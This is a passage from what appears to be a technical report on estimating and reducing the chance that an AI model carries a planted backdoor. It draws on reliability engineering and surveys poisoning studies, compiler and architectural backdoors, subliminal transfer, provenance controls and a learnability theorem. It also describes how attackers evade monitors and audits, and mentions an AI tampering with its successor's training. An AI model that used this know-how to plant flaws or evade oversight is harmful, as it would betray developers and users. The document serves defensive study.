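Strigini and Povyakalo expect regulators and the public to also want some assurance about the remaining 1 − *P*, which a record of safe operation can provide. Suppose a car maker is 50% sure that a system is fault-free, and its fleet then runs for a year without a failure. The chance of another year without failure, for a fleet of the same size, is above 80%, even with the least favorable assumption about the failure rate of a faulty system. If the car maker is 90% sure at the start, the chance is above 95%. Rushby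 and colleagues think that aircraft certification works in a similar way. An aircraft type may make about 1,000 test flights, but a hundred million flights or more over its lifetime. The regulator needs enough confidence only for the first few months of a small fleet, and each safe period then supports confidence in the next, longer one.

A single failure disproves the claim that a product has no faults. Fixing the fault creates a new product, which needs a new argument. Developers often retrain or adjust AI models after release, and each changed model also needs a new argument.

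### A reliable channel and a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby showed how to combine the probability that a system has no faults with an ordinary failure rate. Their main example in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of this code was correct, so the requirement was no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

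Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is some demand on which it would fail. The reactor is in danger only if both fail on the same demand. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails, given B imperfect) × P(B imperfect).

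The next step replaces P(A fails, given B imperfect) with *p*A. B's imperfection is a fixed property that does not depend on which demand arrives, so learning of it does not change the probability that A will mishandle the present demand. Once *p*A and *p*B are known, A's failure and B's imperfection are independent, and the chance that both systems fail is at most *p*A × *p*B.

Assessors could not multiply two ordinary failure rates in this way. If each of two complex systems fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance that both fail on the same demand is usually higher than one in a million, because demands that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other.

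Assessors don't know *p*A and *p*B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may wonder whether the designers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for any cause that would defeat both systems. With *C* = 10^−5, *p*A = 10^−3 and *p*B = 10^−2, the bound is 10^−5 + 10^−3 × 10^−2, or about 2 in 100,000. British assessors often refuse to accept a figure below about 10^−4 or 10^−5, however good the evidence, and Littlewood and Rushby suggest applying the same limit to *C*. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) returned to the problem of linked doubts, which the product bound alone does not solve.

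Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, does not assume that the doubts are independent. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that *p*A is below 10^−4 and 90% confident that *p*B is below 10^−4. They can multiply the two limits and add the two doubts (5% and 10%), which makes them 85% confident that the chance of a joint failure is below 10^−8.

An incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows how a shared cause can defeat a separate monitor. Two engines stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one appeared healthier, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could raise a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood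 and Rushby trace the loss of control and the loss of the warning to the same mistaken idea of how to tell whether a control computer was healthy.

In the coding assistant example, an insider who controls both the data and the monitor is a shared cause of this kind. If the company puts the chance that such an insider attacks successfully at 0.001 (another invented number), it should add this to the 0.0004 from all other cases. The insider then accounts for most of the total, and better monitoring would barely reduce that total.

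### When an attacker chooses the input

The product bound applies to AI most naturally if the model is B and the monitor is A. Serious harm then requires the model to have the flaw and the monitor to miss the resulting behavior. Littlewood and Rushby chose B for its extreme simplicity, and large language models are not simple. But the claim about the model can be narrower than perfection, for example that it has no backdoor planted through its training data.

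A larger difficulty is that the bound assumes demands arrive at random. An attacker who knows how the model is imperfect can look for an input that both activates the flaw and gets past the monitor. If the model has a backdoor, the monitor is then more likely to fail on the inputs that trigger it, so P(A fails, given B imperfect) may be close to 1 even if the monitor rarely misses anything in ordinary traffic. In the worst case, only *p*B and *C* remain in the bound. With the figures from the reactor example, the bound rises by a factor of 500, from about 2 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Repeated attempts by the attacker make this worse, which the section on monitoring covers.

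The car maker's argument fails for a similar reason. A year without failures is evidence about faults that ordinary driving could expose. But if anyone holding a backdoor's secret trigger would wait for a valuable moment to use it, we would expect a year without failures whether or not the backdoor exists.

An attack does not change the probability of fault-freeness, because a model without the flaw cannot fail from it, whichever input the attacker chooses. Strigini and Povyakalo note that the claim can also carry over to any new use of a product with the same range of demands and the same required responses. But giving a model new tools or permissions can widen the range of demands, so developers would have to check that the original claim covers the new ones.

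A developer could also try to make the safeguard perfect instead of the AI system. Littlewood and Rushby discuss aircraft monitors simple enough for engineers to prove correct. They recommend that such monitors check the safety claims themselves rather than the detailed software requirements, because the requirements themselves are often wrong. For an AI agent, the safeguard could be a short program that blocks every payment above a fixed limit. If the program is correct and the agent has no other way to pay, a backdoor in the agent cannot cause a payment above the limit. This works only for harms that a simple rule can recognize, so it would not work for subtly wrong advice.

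### Standards that accept evidence about development

Some industries have long approved critical software largely on evidence about how its makers developed it. DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software (Level A), 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Much of the work is examining requirements, specifications and code, and tracing each to the others. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines safety integrity levels. Each level limits how often the system may fail, and higher levels require stricter methods.

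Neither the objectives nor the methods yield a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues point out that assessors of critical software do not expect to find any faults, and finding some would cast doubt on the whole development process. They therefore propose that assurance work is valuable because it raises confidence that the software has no faults. On this reading, meeting 71 objectives justifies a higher probability that the software is fault-free than meeting 26 does.

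This would be a useful precedent for AI if anyone had measured the effect. According to Strigini and Povyakalo, there are "no scientific bases" for claiming that a given set of precautions achieves a failure rate below a given threshold, although process evidence is often the only evidence developers offer. They add that even knowing the number of faults would not be enough to calculate a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, a survey of research needs, Littlewood and Strigini list more rigorous use of process evidence among the priorities.

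Littlewood and Rushby argue that the safety record of aircraft software built to the stricter levels of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, supports very low probabilities of imperfection. According to Rushby and colleagues, the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights by 2014. But this record comes from ordinary operation, and it concerns software that engineers wrote from a specification and could check against it line by line. A trained model has no such specification for its weights. AI developers can therefore use the same form of argument, but they can't assume the same probabilities.

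### Where a number for P(flaw present) could come from

Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10^−2 and 10^−4 credible for thoroughly verified simple systems, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. For AI models, there are a few conceivable sources for an estimate, but all have serious problems.

The most direct basis for a bound would be a track record. If a process has produced *n* successful products in *n* attempts, and the assessor had no earlier opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next is also successful as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A 2% chance of a flaw would therefore require 48 earlier models from the same process, all without the flaw. Successive AI models often differ in size, data and training method, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no accepted measure of how similar two software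 projects are. The assessor would also need to know that the earlier models were free of the flaw. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that a product with a long, failure-free life can count as nearly fault-free, but this fails for a flaw with a secret trigger, for the same reason as the car maker's quiet year.

A developer could instead multiply the number of flaws expected before an inspection by the share that the inspection misses. If it expected 0.1 flaws per model and the inspection missed 20% of them, an expected 0.02 flaws would remain, which is also an upper limit on the chance that at least one remains. The share missed is hard to measure. Experimenters can plant flaws and count how many an inspection finds, but Bertolino and Strigini warned in 1996 that seeded faults may not resemble real ones, and that for very good software there may be no real faults on record for comparison. The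 same doubt applies to model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. The developer would also need a source for the 0.1.

A bound that does not rest on test findings usually rests on expert judgment. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that people estimate probabilities well only where they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Someone who estimates the chance of an undetectable backdoor may never learn whether the estimate was right.

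Proof can sometimes rule out a flaw, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, which may not match the real one. For instance, a proof that training ran exactly as agreed would not rule out the backdoors in training randomness described earlier. The developer still has to judge how likely the description is to be wrong or incomplete.

For these reasons, many assessors will be able to defend only a ranked judgment, such as "very low". Such a judgment can still show that one training process is safer than another, or that the monitor is a weaker point than the data controls. But assessors cannot multiply it with other estimates, because one reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 50 and another 1 in a million. Writing 0.02 in its place adds precision without adding evidence, and makes the final 0.0004 look like a measurement. A later section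 describes some published safety arguments for AI systems that face this choice.

A developer that cannot defend an estimate of P(flaw present) can work backward from the risk it will accept. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, and the second and third factors are 0.1 and 0.2 as before, P(flaw present) must be at most 0.0001/(0.1 × 0.2) = 0.005. Assessors can then discuss whether the evidence makes a flaw less likely than 1 in 200, which is easier to argue about than whether the probability is "very low". They can also divide the 0.005 among the installation channels, for example 0.002 for data and labels and 0.001 each for randomness, code and direct weight edits. If they cannot say what evidence would justify a channel's figure, the developer has to strengthen that channel's controls, reduce one of the other two factors, or give up the claim.

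## What records and controls on the training process can show

A developer who divides P(flaw present) among the installation channels has to show who could have used each one. The main evidence is records of how the developer made the model and controls on who could change it. This evidence can support three different claims, which people often run together:

- **Identity:** the weights in use are the ones the developer released.
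- **Derivation:** those weights came from a stated set of data, code and random numbers.
- **Harmlessness:** that data and code would not give a model the flaw.

Identity and derivation together do not establish harmlessness. Suppose someone puts poisoned documents on a website and a company's web crawler collects them. If the company trains on its data exactly as planned, signs the resulting weights and delivers them intact, its claims of identity and derivation are both true, but the model may still have a backdoor. Identity does not establish derivation either, since a company can unknowingly sign weights that an employee has altered.

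### Who might plant a flaw

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider four kinds of attacker. They think nation-states are the most likely, and insiders and terrorist organizations moderately likely. The fourth is a misaligned AI system that tampers with its successor's training, which they expect to become possible soon. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or stolen weights.

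Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is the easiest for an attacker to tamper with because it uses huge amounts of public web text. The attacker needs no access to the company, but cannot control which documents pass its filters. Post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant, relies mostly on private data, so an attacker usually needs an insider, though the insider can study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne report a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, which then let users bypass the model's safeguards.

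They give direct editing of the weights a lower priority because it leaves traces, such as weights set to zero or a sudden rise in the model's error. But these are signs of crude sabotage. The signature backdoor described earlier would not raise the error, because it leaves every ordinary output unchanged. A developer therefore cannot rule out weight editing just because the model's performance looks normal.

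Banerjee and Aarne consider all the defenses against tampering "significantly underdeveloped". The research organization RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for protecting a model's integrity.

### Checking that the weights are the released ones

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same fingerprint under a modern hash function. The developer computes the hash of the finished weights and signs it with a private key. A customer can recompute the hash and check the signature to confirm that someone with the key approved exactly these weights. This protects against a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned version trained separately.

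The signature has to cover the file that runs. Matsuoka lists several people who could add a backdoor after release, including anyone who fine-tunes the model, merges it with another or quantizes it (stores its weights at lower precision to save memory). Each of them produces a new file, which the original signature does not cover. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) cites an attack by Ma and colleagues in which the backdoor is inactive at full precision and becomes active when someone quantizes the model. The original weights could then have a valid signature and pass every test even though the quantized copy would be dangerous.

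Customers who use a model over the internet cannot compute its hash. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly checking the weights on the provider's servers against a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also warn that someone could swap the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. A malicious system prompt could contain a backdoor's trigger.

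### Limiting who can make changes

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies require more than one person to approve any change to a dataset and any release of a model. They also recommend write-once storage, which lets people add records but not alter or delete them. The logs should show who approved a release, what testing was done and how the model was supposed to behave. Periodically rehashing the stored data would reveal unauthorized changes.

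The value of two-person approval depends on what the second person can recognize. Suppose 50 engineers can change the training code, and each has a 0.1% chance of being an attacker. If any of them can act alone, the chance of at least one attacker is about 5%. If a malicious change needs two attackers, the chance falls to about 0.12%, roughly 40 times lower.

This assumes that an honest reviewer always spots a malicious change. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious component added to a network's design. If reviewers miss 63% of malicious changes, the chance of a successful attack is still about 3% (5% × 0.63). The calculation also assumes that attackers are independent of one another, which would be wrong if one intelligence service recruited several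 engineers.

Senior executives are harder to guard against because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Write-once logs do not prevent this, and they preserve false entries along with true ones. They mainly help investigators find out later who did what. The controls also slow down ordinary work, which Banerjee and Aarne think discourages companies from adopting them.

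### Checking how the weights were made

A build attestation is a signed statement from the system that ran a job, giving hashes of the job's inputs and outputs. For a training run, the inputs would be the data, code and settings, and the output would be the final weights. An attestation takes little effort to produce, but anyone who controls the system can make it sign a false one. An auditor would have to repeat some of the computation to check the statement independently.

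Repeating a training run requires detailed records. For each training step, Banerjee and Aarne consider storing the weights before and after, the data batch, the random seeds and several other items, but they expect this to need too much storage. For example, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. The developer could instead save it every 1,000 steps, which takes 200 terabytes, and let an auditor re-run some of the 100 intervals. If the developer cheated in only one interval, an auditor who re-runs five has a 5% chance of including it. The developer has to hand over the hashes of all the saved models before learning which intervals the auditor will choose.

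Even an honest re-run may not match the original. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In arithmetic that keeps about seven digits, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. AI chips perform many additions in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. The differences start tiny but can grow over thousands of steps. The auditor therefore has to accept some mismatch, and an attacker may be able to hide a change within it. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training. Banerjee and Aarne say that auditors who cannot reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out foul play, and they call for more research on training that always gives the same result.

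Proof-of-learning, introduced by Jia and colleagues, lets a trainer prove that they did the computation needed to train a model. According to Clifford and colleagues, it is meant to address model theft and training shared among several parties. It is weak evidence against backdoors, because training on poisoned data takes just as much computation as training on clean data. If the verifier checks the proof by repeating some of the computation, small mismatches are again a problem.

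### Proofs that do not reveal the data

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. To prove how they trained a model, the trainer first publishes cryptographic commitments, which fix the data and weights without revealing them. In *ZKBoost* (2026), a valid proof establishes that the trainer knows a dataset from which the stated training algorithm produces this model. This is the strictest form of the derivation claim, since it does not rely on the trainer's logs or machines. *ZKBoost* applies it to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

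Cryptographic proofs of training are far too slow for larger models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early work covered simple models such as logistic regression. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, a system called VeriML needed 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that normally takes 1.5 seconds. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that another system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. They consider proving every step of a large language model's training impractical with current techniques.

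Their own method proves a test result instead. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on it. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The score is more trustworthy because the trainer cannot adapt the model to the test, but it is still a test result and would miss a secret trigger.

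The ZkAudit system is more useful for checking data. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the developer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later request any calculation on the data or weights and get a proof that the answer is correct. For example, the auditor could count the documents that contain a suspicious phrase without seeing the rest of the data. The auditor would have to know which phrase to look for, however.

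### Random numbers and the order of the data

A proof of derivation can still leave the trainer free to choose the random numbers, and for some networks that choice alone is enough to plant an undetectable backdoor, as discussed earlier. A trainer can also plant a backdoor by reordering the training data, as in an attack by Shumailov and colleagues that Clifford and colleagues cite. Every item in the dataset could be harmless, so reviewing the data would not reveal the attack.

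Someone other than the trainer can set the initial weights and the order of the data. The trainer first publishes hashes of the data and code. An outsider then supplies a random number, called a seed, and a standard algorithm expands it into those weights, that order and every other random choice. The hashes come first because a trainer who knew the seed in advance could adapt the data or code to it.

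The trainer also shouldn't be able to discard a seed and ask for another. If each seed has a one in a million chance of producing the result an attacker wants, trying 1,000 seeds raises the chance to about one in a thousand. An auditor therefore needs a record of every run the trainer started, including those the trainer says crashed.

If the two sides do not trust each other, each can commit to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them to make the seed. The seed is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random. If either side refuses to reveal its number, the audit has to count as failed, or that side could keep starting over until it liked the result.

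### Compilers and network designs

Before a model can run, a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular chip. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in a program's source code.

Clifford and colleagues did the same with a neural network. The compiler inserts their backdoor, ImpNet, when it translates the model, so the backdoor is not in the data, the weights or the original design. Its trigger is a pattern of repetition. In one demonstration, a harmful-content filter let harmful text through when the word "and" appeared at certain intervals. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on clean inputs.

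The image version has a 300-bit trigger, which nobody could guess, but the text version's trigger has only 22 bits, or about four million possibilities. Clifford and colleagues found that the text pattern does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, and they consider it too hard to search for. But it is hard to find rather than undetectable, because a tester who knew what kind of pattern to look for and could run 1,000 inputs a second would try all the possibilities in about 70 minutes.

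A model with this backdoor could have correctly signed weights, clean data and a training run that an auditor had reproduced exactly, so the developer also has to show where the compiler came from. Clifford and colleagues argue that records of origin need to cover the whole process, including the network's design, the compiler and the hardware. They describe how the backdoor could enter through a model compiled by someone else, a compiler that nobody has checked, or new code contributed to a widely used compiler.

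An attacker can also build a backdoor into a network's design. According to Childress and colleagues, Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of such a network and retrained it on clean data. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor from poisoned data worked less than 2% of the time after the same treatment. Retraining from scratch therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor that is part of the design.

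It is hard to say how common these backdoors are. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings of all kinds, including some designs that looked like backdoors. Childress and colleagues point out that nobody has publicly shown that the suspicious parts of these designs can be triggered, so the scan does not provide a starting estimate for P(flaw present).

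### How few poisoned documents are enough

The claim that the data is harmless is the hardest to support, because a very small amount of bad data can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more data, as developers normally do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words), to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

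The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The number of documents mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and it held as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

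The figure of 250 applies to one simple backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish. That is much less dangerous than inserting a subtle security hole, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior needs more data. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, but further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

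Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor and put their models through clean post-training. The models had up to four billion parameters and learned to carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The backdoor made them issue a command to download and run an attacker's script. The trigger was either a file path containing a certain company's name or a rare string of symbols. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the file path and 10.5% of prompts containing the symbols.

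That 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and the rare string, the figure fell to 1.4%. A backdoor that survives post-training and does real damage may therefore need far more than 250 documents. However, success rose with model size in these experiments, and the largest models in use are much bigger than those tested.

### What a review of the data can find

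A developer might try to rule out poisoning by having people read a random sample of the data. Suppose one document in a million is poisoned, which is roughly the rate in the experiment with 13 billion parameters if documents average 1,000 tokens. A random sample of a million documents then contains at least one poisoned document with probability 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. By the rule of three, a 95% chance requires a sample of three million. At one minute per document, even the smaller sample would take a full-time reader more than eight years.

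The reader also has to recognize the bad document. If readers notice only one bad document in ten, the chance that a review of a million documents finds anything falls from 63% to about 10%. The documents in the gibberish experiment would be easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues had most success with documents that stated the trigger and the command in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when it was told exactly how the attack worked and what the backdoor did.

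Larger datasets make sampling even less useful. A dataset of 100 trillion tokens would hold about 100 billion documents of the same length, so 250 bad ones would be one in 400 million. A random sample of a million documents would have a 0.25% chance of containing at least one of them.

Automatic filters can check every document, but they need to be extremely accurate. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that these would make up only 0.00029% of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. A filter that strict would also discard a lot of good data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad documents to check that the filters are working. This shows whether someone has disabled a filter, but not whether the filter would catch a new kind of attack.

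Some training methods have a proven limit on how much a given number of poisoned examples can change the model. Such limits, which the next section covers, could make a small number of undetected poisoned examples acceptable.

### Data from other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported the effect, and *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes it. A "teacher" model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

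Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can spread from one model to another through number sequences. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on number sequences from the teacher that contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names. In another experiment, training on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess raised the share of games in which the student tried to cheat from 10.9% to 58.3%. The strength of the effect varied with the training setup, and the student never fully matched the teacher.

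A person reading the numbers would have no reason to object to them. It is more useful to know which model wrote them, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the source model for every piece of generated data. Models that only grade other models need records too, because *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can pass from a grader to a student through the grader's scores.

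The effect seems to depend on how closely the two models are related. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between models built from the same base model but not between models built from different ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen model families. This suggests that developers should be most careful with data from earlier versions of the same model. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary text, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between different kinds of model, so using data from an unrelated model does not guarantee that traits won't transfer.

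Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no way to detect subliminal learning, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has since presented a method that it says can identify and prevent the transfer.

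Until such methods have been tested more widely, a developer that trains on another model's output has to include that model's P(flaw present) in its own estimate. The same applies to the models that produced that model's training data, and to any earlier models in the chain.

### How far this lowers the risk, and for whom

Records and controls mainly lower P(flaw present), and only for planted flaws. If honest training produces an emergent flaw, a perfect re-run will produce it again. Records and controls hardly change the other two factors, although protecting the system prompt removes one way for a trigger to reach the model.

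The earlier example gave each installation channel its own figure for P(flaw present). The figure for randomness is the easiest to defend, if an outsider supplies the seed and someone verifies that training used it. Re-running the training can support the figure for weight edits, but only for the intervals that the auditor repeats, and only if the unavoidable mismatches between the re-run and the original are too small to hide a backdoor. The figure for code depends heavily on whether reviewers can spot malicious changes and whether the compiler is trustworthy. The figure for data is the hardest to defend, because anyone can publish text on the web, and sampling and filtering are unlikely to catch every bad document.

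The same evidence can reassure a developer more than an outside auditor. A developer can see all the records and reasonably rely on two-person approval to limit what one employee can do. An outside auditor has to consider that the developer might be the attacker. Internal logs and approvals are then weak evidence because the developer controls them. The auditor needs to supply the random seed, choose which training intervals to re-run, and check the results independently.

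A customer who downloads a model usually gets only the weights and perhaps a signature. The signature makes it very unlikely that the weights were swapped during delivery, but the customer has to trust the developer or an auditor about everything that happened earlier. A customer who uses the model over the internet also has to trust the provider about which model is running.

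## What poisoned training data can and cannot install

An attacker who publishes text on the web is hard to keep out, but has less power than an insider. They can add examples to the training data, but the developer's training procedure determines what the model learns from them, so the attacker cannot install some kinds of backdoor.

### Installing a rule means learning it

Some of the cryptographic backdoors described earlier stay hidden even from someone who reads the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker cannot get similar protection just by poisoning data, provided that the attacker influences training only through the labels on the poisoned examples.

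Kaneko treats the trigger as a rule that classifies every input as a trigger or not. The rule can be as simple as "contains this word" or as loose as "has this style of writing". To install it, the attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels each one according to the rule, and pairs the triggers with the harmful response. The network's design, initial weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on the rule. The attacker may choose the distribution with the rule in mind, but the backdoor must work on new inputs from the same distribution. It works if the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and on almost nothing else. The second condition rules out a model that always misbehaves, which would respond to every trigger without having learned any rule.

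The proof is short:

1. The attacker trains a model on *m* labeled examples. Suppose it then misbehaves on at least 95% of new triggers and at most 5% of other inputs.
2. Anyone can use this model to predict whether a new input is a trigger, by running it and seeing whether it misbehaves. The prediction is right at least 95% of the time.
3. Training followed by this check therefore starts from *m* labeled examples and ends with accurate predictions about new inputs, so it is a learning algorithm for the rule.
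4. Training used no information about the rule except the labels. A defender with *m* labeled examples from the same distribution can repeat it and get an equally accurate copy.

Poisoning cannot install a rule that no feasible algorithm can learn, because a successful attack would itself be an algorithm that learns the rule. For example, poisoning cannot install a rule based on a keyed function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. If poisoning did install a rule, a defender can rebuild it from no more labeled examples than the attacker used. The defender can then recognize and block triggers, although being able to recognize a trigger is not always enough to produce one.

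Hiding a secret key in the prompt or the weights doesn't help the attacker. A defender who sees the whole prompt can read a key placed there, and a key in the weights got there through the labels, so the proof applies. Kaneko extends the argument to poisoned preference data, in which people or models rank pairs of responses, as long as the attacker could have computed that data from labeled examples.

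### Easy and hard rules on real models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the models learned to answer triggers with a fixed hostile phrase. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

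The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers, using as many labeled examples as the attacker used. The table gives each side's accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
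| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Both sides started near chance with ten triggers. With more triggers, they improved together under the easy rule, but neither improved under the hard rule. Both rules had a secret key, so the key alone did not protect the easy one. The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, which is too small for cryptographic security, but it defeats the gradient-based training that attackers use.

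The attack with the hard rule did not fail completely. The models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized many of the attacker's triggers without learning to recognize new ones. An attacker who needs only one working trigger could use one of those the model memorized.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. The designers built these attacks to evade particular detectors, but this did not make the trigger rules harder to learn from examples.

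In all these tests the defender received correct labels. A further experiment tested a defender who had to obtain them. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With correct labels, attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 5% error. Kaneko then used Piccolo, a trigger inversion method, which searches for inputs that produce a given harmful output. Piccolo suggested likely triggers, and the labels recorded whether the backdoored model misbehaved.

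This required no extra examples for one or two strings. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. At nine strings, some of the five runs missed the target even with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most of them did. Kaneko also gave the search the exact harmful response to look for, which a real defender often would not know.

### The missing examples

The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, but a flaw is undetectable precisely when no test produces such an example. Suppose the trigger is a random string of 128 bits. The rule "contains this string" is about as easy to learn as any, and an attacker can probably install it by poisoning, since 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A defender who saw a few triggered inputs side by side would spot the string.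 Without them, the defender can only guess the string, and the theorem does not make a correct guess more likely.

Kaneko makes clear that the proof compares how hard a rule is to rebuild with how hard it is to install, once both sides have examples. It does not cover whether the defender can get examples, or whether anyone can detect that a backdoor exists, find a single trigger, or remove the behavior.

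Examples could come from the developer's own training data, if the developer is the victim, or from a log of real attacks. In the first case, the developer does not know which examples are poisoned. In the second, investigators cannot use past triggers to produce a new one if the backdoor relies on digital signatures, but they can at least learn to recognize the next trigger if the backdoor came from poisoned labels. A few incidents might be enough for a fixed phrase, but a subtle rule that took thousands of examples to install could take thousands of incidents to reconstruct. The theorem is therefore more useful for limiting repeated harm than for lowering P(flaw present).

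The proof also does not cover everything that someone with access to the data could do. It excludes tampering with the weights or the random numbers, and backdoors that consult an outside service. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimized against the secret rule, because information about the rule then enters through the inputs as well as the labels. This last exclusion affects the attackers developers can least control, people who publish web pages, because they can write whatever they like. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness this way, but has not proved that one is impossible.

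The work is a single-author preprint from October 2026. The proof is short enough to check quickly, but other researchers have had little time to repeat the experiments.

### Putting the answer to a vote
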